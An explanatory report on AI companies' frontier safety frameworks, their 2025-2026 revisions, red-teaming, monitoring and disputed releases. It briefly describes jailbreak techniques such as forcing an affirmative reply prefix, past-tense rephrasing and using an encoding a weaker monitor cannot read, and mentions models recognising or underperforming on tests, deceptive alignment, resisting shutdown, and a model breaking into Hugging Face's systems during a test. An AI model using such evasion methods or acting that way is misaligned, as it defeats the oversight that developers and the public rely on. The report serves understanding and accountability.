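# Monitoring, red-teaming and constraint frameworks for powerful AI models: what changed in practice during 2025, and the evidence that they reduce risk

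## How the frameworks are meant to reduce risk, and where they stood at the start of 2025

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when a risk appears. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They cover general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, such as those behind the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They mostly address catastrophic risks, in which a model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carries out a serious cyberattack, or acts on its own in ways its developer cannot control. Companies began to publish these policies in 2023, as voluntary promises about models that did not exist yet. In 2025 some companies decided that such models now existed,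 or might.

### Constraint, red-teaming and monitoring

The frameworks centre on a company's promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. A safeguard is any measure that stops, detects or limits harmful use or behaviour of a model. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and ASL-3 is the first level to require much more than the company's 2023 practice. OpenAI uses the label High capability for the level at which it may not deploy a model without robust safeguards.

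*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, the research organisation that did much to devise the idea, uses biological weapons as an example. If a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would need to prevent every user, inside or outside the company, from getting that help. It would also need security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and running it without restrictions. A developer that could not keep users from getting such help should not deploy the model, even internally. If its security was not good enough to prevent theft, it should protect the weights as well as it could and build no more such models until its security improved.

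Thresholds for weapons usually depend on uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery (producing live virus in a laboratory), some with a frontier model and others with the internet alone. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, a success rate of one in ten in the internet group, for example, would correspond to about one in three in the model group. Someone with a feasible protocol would still have to carry it out in a laboratory to produce a virus.

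A framework needs two rounds of testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how members of this industry body carry them out. A developer first checks whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Safeguards include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, verifying who its users are, and running a classifier guard, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs in real time and blocks a defined class of harmful content.

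No single safeguard is reliable, so developers stack them, a strategy called defence in depth. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for policymakers, compares this with infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together cut infections substantially. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together let through one in a thousand if they failed independently. But attackers look for ways to make the layers fail together, or to disable one. AISI gives the example of an attacker who talks to a capable model in a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not understand, which makes the monitor useless.

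In red-teaming, people or programs play the adversary and look for failures in a model or its safeguards, so that developers can find them before a real attacker does. They usually use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In one simple kind, which AISI described in 2024, the user instructs the model to begin its reply with words such as "Sure, I'm happy to help". A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. Failing to find a jailbreak does not show that a safeguard is sound, because the result depends on who was on the red team, what instructions and tools they had, and how many rounds of attack they ran.

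Testers also cannot foresee everything that people will try once a model is public. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Companies therefore also monitor their models after release. A classifier guard checks conversations as they happen. Offline monitoring, a slower and more thorough review of stored conversations, can catch what the guard missed and lead the company to close an account or repair a safeguard. Some companies publish threat reports, which describe misuse they detected on their own service and how they responded. A system card, published with a model, describes its safeguards and the safety tests run before release.

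These frameworks depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer monitor or restrict its use. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, and whoever runs it can switch off any extra monitoring model.

### The chain from a policy to less harm

A company can do all these things and still prevent nothing. For a framework to reduce real harm from misuse, five things have to hold:

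- Link 1: The company's tests detect the dangerous ability.
- Link 2: The company acts on the result.
- Link 3: The safeguard resists attackers.
- Link 4: Blocked attackers have no equal substitute.
- Link 5: The help withheld would have mattered.

The claim that these frameworks reduce risk depends on several steps, and it can fail if any one of them does. For example, even a perfect classifier guard on one company's model would not stop a terrorist who can get the same help from a downloaded model. Studies usually test one step at a time, and readers can easily mistake a good result for one step as evidence for the whole claim.

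The evidence for link 1 consists of the capability tests in system cards and research on whether such tests can be trusted. Multiple-choice tests sometimes overstate a model's ability because the model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Underestimating ability is more worrying, because a model that underperforms when tested could look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. In 2023, METR also worried about false alarms, since a company can't use a test that constantly raises the alarm to decide when to stop.

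Link 2 can be checked by comparing what a policy requires with what the company disclosed when it released a model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They also note that outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply with their frameworks, partly because the frameworks are recent and no standardised external audit exists.

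Controlled attacks test link 3 most directly, because a red team can record how long an attack took and how much it extracted. Observing real use shows what actual offenders try, which red-teamers cannot show, but a company can report only the misuse it notices.

Link 4, substitution, is largely outside any one company's control. A blocked user can switch to another model or tool that gives similar help, and the supply of substitutes keeps growing. AISI, drawing on outside data, estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a safeguard on a leading model mainly delays misuse rather than preventing it permanently. AISI calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and others can prepare for an ability before it becomes cheap and common. Evidence on this link can come from comparisons between models, threat reports that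 show offenders moving between tools, and risk models that estimate step by step how a stronger safeguard changes the expected harm.

The fifth link is the hardest to observe because the harms are so rare. Researchers can run trials in which one group of people uses a model and another uses ordinary tools, then compare what each group accomplishes. Records of real incidents can show whether a model's help made a difference to an offender, and risk models try to use such results to estimate casualties or losses. A successful jailbreak is limited evidence for this link because, as AISI cautions, a model's compliance with a harmful request does not establish whether the answer was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

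A link can also partly hold. Safeguards that take a specialist a day to jailbreak have not stopped the specialist, but they may well stop amateurs, whom the weapons thresholds mostly concern. Where the danger lies in a model's own conduct, link 3 becomes the question of whether the safeguards work against the model itself, and link 4 no longer applies.

### The state of practice before 2025

The policies date from September 2023, when Anthropic published the first of them. Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic put the language models of the time, including its own, at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous ability, but the information they gave was either too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine would provide.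 ASL-3 would begin with models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic promised to have world-class red-teamers test any ASL-3 model, and not to deploy it if they found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement on the British government's proposals, says that perhaps the most notable part of the policy is the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's safety procedures fall behind.

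METR, then called ARC Evals, had contributed to Anthropic's policy and published its own general description of such policies a week later. METR hoped they would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would halt only if tests found something dangerous. It did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough, and valued them partly as practice for regulation. It also suggested an escape clause in case a careful company stopped and its rivals rushed ahead. The company could continue after exhausting its other options, provided that it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

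Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), obliged each of them to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and state what it would do if a model reached one. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company was not to develop or deploy the model.

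That promise is strong, but it was voluntary and left the companies a good deal of discretion. They set their own thresholds, though with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments, and could withhold details from the public on grounds of safety or commercial sensitivity. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks.

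Practice lagged behind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted only three detailed public policies in November 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Four major developers had also agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

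The safeguards of the time were easy to bypass. In May 2024 AISI reported basic attacks on four publicly available models. The testers either pasted a harmful question into a prepared template or followed a short procedure that another model could automate. Within five attempts, every model complied at least once with almost every question. AISI also applied the attacks to harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial loss of accuracy, so the harmful answers may well have been correct too. Universal jailbreaks were also easy to find. AISI later compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier system's defences against biological misuse, using a vulnerability that was already public.

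By the start of 2025, no company had released a model under the heightened safeguards that its framework required for more dangerous capabilities, so none had yet had to keep its most important commitments. Anthropic still applied the ASL-2 standard to all its models under the version of its framework adopted in October 2024. METR noted that OpenAI had rated its o1-preview model "medium" in September 2024 because the model could help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats. "Medium" was the highest rating at which OpenAI's framework then allowed a model to be deployed.

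By March 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so most of the growth came around the deadline set at Seoul. A November update to the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recounted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models under enhanced safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help someone create biological weapons. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California passed a law, SB 53, with transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. The best-defended systems became harder to break. AISI compared two, and an expert needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the later one. Companies published more evidence that criminals and state-linked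 groups were using their models in cyberattacks. Testing before release, on which every framework depends, became less reliable as models got better at recognising tests.

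## What the written policies commit companies to, and how they were revised

To judge whether a company acted on a worrying test result (link 2), readers need to know what it had promised to do. In December 2025 METR compared the promises in the twelve published policies. All twelve describe measures against misuse of a deployed model, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and the one that doesn't is from Naver, a Korean internet company. Nine set capability thresholds. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

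Nine policies give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six contain both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon, xAI and Naver promise only to halt deployment, but an unreleased model could still be stolen or do damage inside the company that built it. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, makes neither promise, and its framework deals mainly with more everyday harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

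METR's count shows whether a policy contains an element but gives little indication of how demanding that element is. Judging that requires reading the policy's wording.

### The biological thresholds compared

Most of the policies cover biological weapons. The three leading companies each set a threshold for when a model gives too much help to non-experts, but they define it differently.

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What the help leads to | Point of comparison |
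|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | They can "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | None given |
| OpenAI, High | "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | They can create "known biological or chemical threats" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Additional "expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

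If the policies are read literally, a model that enabled a beginner to make a known toxin, but not to spread it, would reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so the company must estimate how often attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do before it can say whether a model has crossed it.

The baseline for measuring uplift also matters. OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT and stays fixed. If a company compared its model with whatever else was on the market, every rival release would shrink the measured uplift, and the company could conclude that even a dangerous model added little. None of the three thresholds contains a number. The uplift that AISI measured among novices writing virus protocols sounds like "significant" help (Anthropic's word) or "meaningful" help (OpenAI's), but a company could disagree without contradicting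 its own policy.

Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. This test arguably excludes any help that people could get elsewhere, but the scenarios are unusually concrete. One describes small groups of people with low or moderate skill who can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

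xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relies on numerical benchmarks more than most, but its framework describes them as measures that it "may utilize". An earlier draft was firmer. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. The company's Grok 4 model had by then exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability.

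### The revisions of 2025

Anthropic revised its policy twice in the two months before it activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. Version 2.1, of 31 March, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. It also split the AI research threshold into one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress.

Version 2.1 also dropped Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, which was meant to identify the next danger threshold before the company approached it. Anthropic instead committed to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the old commitment added needless complexity.

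When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, the journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to the change in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025). He pointed out that the company's main version history did not mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show whether a model was getting close to those thresholds, and that these were missing. He is right about the text, since Anthropic's own changelog records the decision. It is harder to tell whether the change made any difference to Opus 4, because Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections,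 but outsiders had no preset tests against which to check this.

Version 2.2, published on 14 May, eight days before the activation, narrowed the security standard that Anthropic was about to apply. Until then, the company had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it committed to stopping. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that help with weapons becomes dangerous when large numbers of people can use a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to make this possible. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights.

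That argument is flawed because a single thief could publish the weights, giving large numbers of people a model without safeguards. A company that relaxes a standard a week before declaring compliance will also have trouble convincing outsiders that the change was only a clarification.

On 15 April, OpenAI replaced its framework with *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), which tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat; for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

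In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, praised the clearer connection between tests and safeguards and the new attention to misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) inside the company. But OpenAI generally did not specify how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the site thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

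Two other changes drew criticism. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion partly needs a society-wide response, but did not think this excused the company. He pointed to the Critical level in OpenAI's previous version, which described content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action". OpenAI publishes criteria for including a risk, for example that the harm be severe and new, but Stelling and colleagues found no explanation of why the excluded categories do not meet them.

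OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked this clause to growing competitive pressure. One argument for the clause is that withholding help from a would-be attacker achieves less if a rival's model already provides the same help (link 4). But the clause also lets the least careful company influence how careful OpenAI has to be, and if several companies adopt similar clauses, they can all loosen their standards together.

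Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its treatment of misalignment in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 22 September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) highlighted the possibility that a model might resist being switched off. Version 2.0, from February, had already covered deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) records.

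Version 3.0 also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Five months earlier, OpenAI had decided that persuasion, a very similar risk, did not belong in a framework about severe harm. Google DeepMind told Axios that it had built new tests for this ability, including studies with human participants. Google DeepMind (2025) also described a fuller risk assessment, which ends with an explicit decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

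### How much the texts pin down

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure how specific these commitments are. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each of the twelve frameworks on all of them. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Firmer wording scores higher, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the four areas and a second researcher scored governance, then two others checked all the scores for consistency.

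Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median | Highest single company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
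| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The 54% is perhaps the most useful number in the study, because some company has already made each of the commitments behind it, which counters the objection that stronger commitments are impractical. Governance has the most room for easy improvement. Only Anthropic describes a senior officer responsible for risk in any detail, and seven companies say nothing about internal audit. In other areas the whole industry is weak. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and almost none has a process for discovering kinds of risk it has not thought of yet.

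The study also qualifies METR's count of promises to halt. Most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development, and often don't specify who makes the final decision. Outsiders can therefore be unable to predict whether a company would stop, even if its policy includes a condition for stopping.

The scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure written policies rather than conduct, so a company can score well on promises it breaks, or badly because it documents careful practices thinly. A company can also earn credit for a poor commitment, such as a precise threshold set far too high. Scoring involves judgement, and the ranking depends on which evidence is counted. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which counts evidence such as published safety research, gives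 Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it removes a third of the risk, because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational and the researchers assume rather than show that a better framework makes models safer.

Anthropic's first year under its policy illustrates the case for loose wording. Anthropic had promised to run its evaluations every three months. It finished one round three days late and had to report this as a shortfall, although it thought the extra time had improved the tests. It had also promised tests with a sixfold margin of scale, which its methods could not reliably provide. Some of the tests it had named in advance became outdated. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility, and in October 2024 it stopped committing to specific tests. Microsoft likewise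 defends its qualitative thresholds by saying that the science is young.

This argument is persuasive for testing methods, which do change from month to month. I would not extend it to what happens after a test, because a company does not need a mature science of evaluation to name who decides on a pause or to commit to withholding a model until its safeguards are ready.

 

Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be sensible while so much is technically uncertain. They conclude that the frameworks work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping others hold those companies to account.

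### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained the strongest promise in any of these texts. It still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any safeguard already in place.

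The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are nearly the same for models that can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic commits to keeping protections for these models at least as strong as ASL-3. They differ more for models that could automate AI research. For these, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not steal or misuse the model, which would probably require security at about level 4 on the five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes ambitious security research, logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following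 them unilaterally".

Its reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one company stopped while the others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He says Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

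Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- **It has a clear lead.** If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
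- **All its competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in version 3.1 it says explicitly that it remains free to do so. But it was always free to pause, and the old commitment was valuable because it required a pause in some cases.

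Critics emphasize that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, recounts an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin gave this as one of his reasons for doubting the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered by listing costly choices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those choices are evidence about the company's character, but they do not restore the commitment. Karnofsky makes a better defence by arguing that a promise the company would have revised under pressure was never worth as much as it seemed.

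The new policy replaces the promise to stop mostly with disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report on all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the report, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, it must examine that argument openly, and the report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to oversee the company's mission. This is close to the escape clause that METR proposed in 2023, which would have let a company continue if it admitted that its scaling was no longer safe.

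Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains more than test scores. Its case on misaligned models rests on eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also lists weaknesses in the case, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic must obtain outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions, or if the Trust asks for a review. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a report is adequate.

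The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers. A goal with a deadline is easier to check than a promise of acceptable risk, though Anthropic both chose this goal and judged whether it had met it.

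Anthropic then amended the policy four times by July. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 revised the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic admits has been hard to define. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects two years' normal AI progress in one year, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. For example, if computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold.

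On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Five days earlier, METR had judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Under version 2.2, crossing the threshold would have raised the question of whether Anthropic could continue without stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, it leads to the company's own list of measures, and to a delay only in the two situations described above. Anthropic said it was still evaluating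 the implications.

Anthropic then slowed down, though its policy had not clearly required it to. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing these steps, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for a slower pace. He hopes to formalise the measures over time, but until that happens Anthropic can withdraw them without amending any policy.

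### Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2026

Google DeepMind tightened its framework again on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also raises the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from its own standard eleven months earlier, so the two companies' policies now differ on whether to defend against them at this level of risk.

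In May, OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. But the new document's risk tiers include harmful manipulation, which closely resembles a category the company had dropped a year before.

In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in a document that largely dated from 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 1 September, while it was still deciding what the next version should require, OpenAI placed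 a model at Critical, the framework's most demanding level, for the first time. *Path to Astra* gives the reason, which is that the model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

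## Whether companies did what they had written: compliance records, outside reviews and the new laws

A promise to act on a worrying test result reduces risk only if the company keeps it. As Bengio and colleagues noted, hardly anyone outside the companies has checked, partly because there is no standard external audit. Many of the promises also concern internal practices that outsiders rarely see, such as how hard staff push a model during testing or who can access its weights. Safety documents are an exception, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its report, so the best-known disputes of 2025 were about missing safety documents.

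### Three disputed releases

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to anyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, later compiled a timeline of these events. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card (its name for a system card) because it considered the release "experimental". Google published a six-page card on 16 April. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". In the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google put off its detailed technical report until the 2.5 series became generally available. It published a longer document in late June, three months after the public release.

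*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) identifies three pledges by Google that applied. At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety test results, on all major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar pledges under a G7 code of conduct later that year and again in Seoul. None of the passages quoted in the article sets a deadline, so the delay went against the purpose of the pledges more clearly than against their wording.

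Google's silence about outside testers is harder to excuse. The Seoul text obliges companies to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. *Fortune* asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and the company did not answer. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter from PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers check its models, including Gemini 2.5. But Google told *Time* that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it in March. Tests at that stage could not have affected the decision to release the model, though they could help with later versions.

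OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report. It argued that none was required because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI had published such reports for its earlier fine-tuned models. It also described tests by SplxAI, a red-teaming company, which found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass its safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it had some interest in an alarming result. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people but only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test called StrongReject, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini.

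OpenAI's answer is consistent with the White House wording, which covers only models that advance the state of the art. But the company releasing a model also decides whether it meets that standard, and a less capable model can still be easier to misuse than the best one available.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, also without a system card. It had signed the Seoul commitments, though not the White House ones. The company did not reply when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who advises xAI, wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered whether the results would have called for extra safeguards.

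xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after Grok 4's release. On a test about practical problems in virology laboratories, the version of Grok 4 on xAI's website scored 71%, against 22.1% for human experts. On a test of spotting errors in biological protocols, it scored 44%, against 38.4% for experts. xAI said that because of these abilities it had added filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and it rated the overall risk of malicious use as low. But the card describes the versions on offer when xAI wrote it, so it does not establish which protections the model had in July. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, the model's page in the catalogue of Microsoft's cloud service, reports that in the company's own tests Grok 4 was less aligned than other models offered there and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

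None of these delays has led to any known harm, and a late document does not prove that a company skipped its tests. The Grok 4 case matters most because frameworks are meant to ensure that companies act on strong results in biology, and for six weeks nobody outside xAI could tell whether it had done so.

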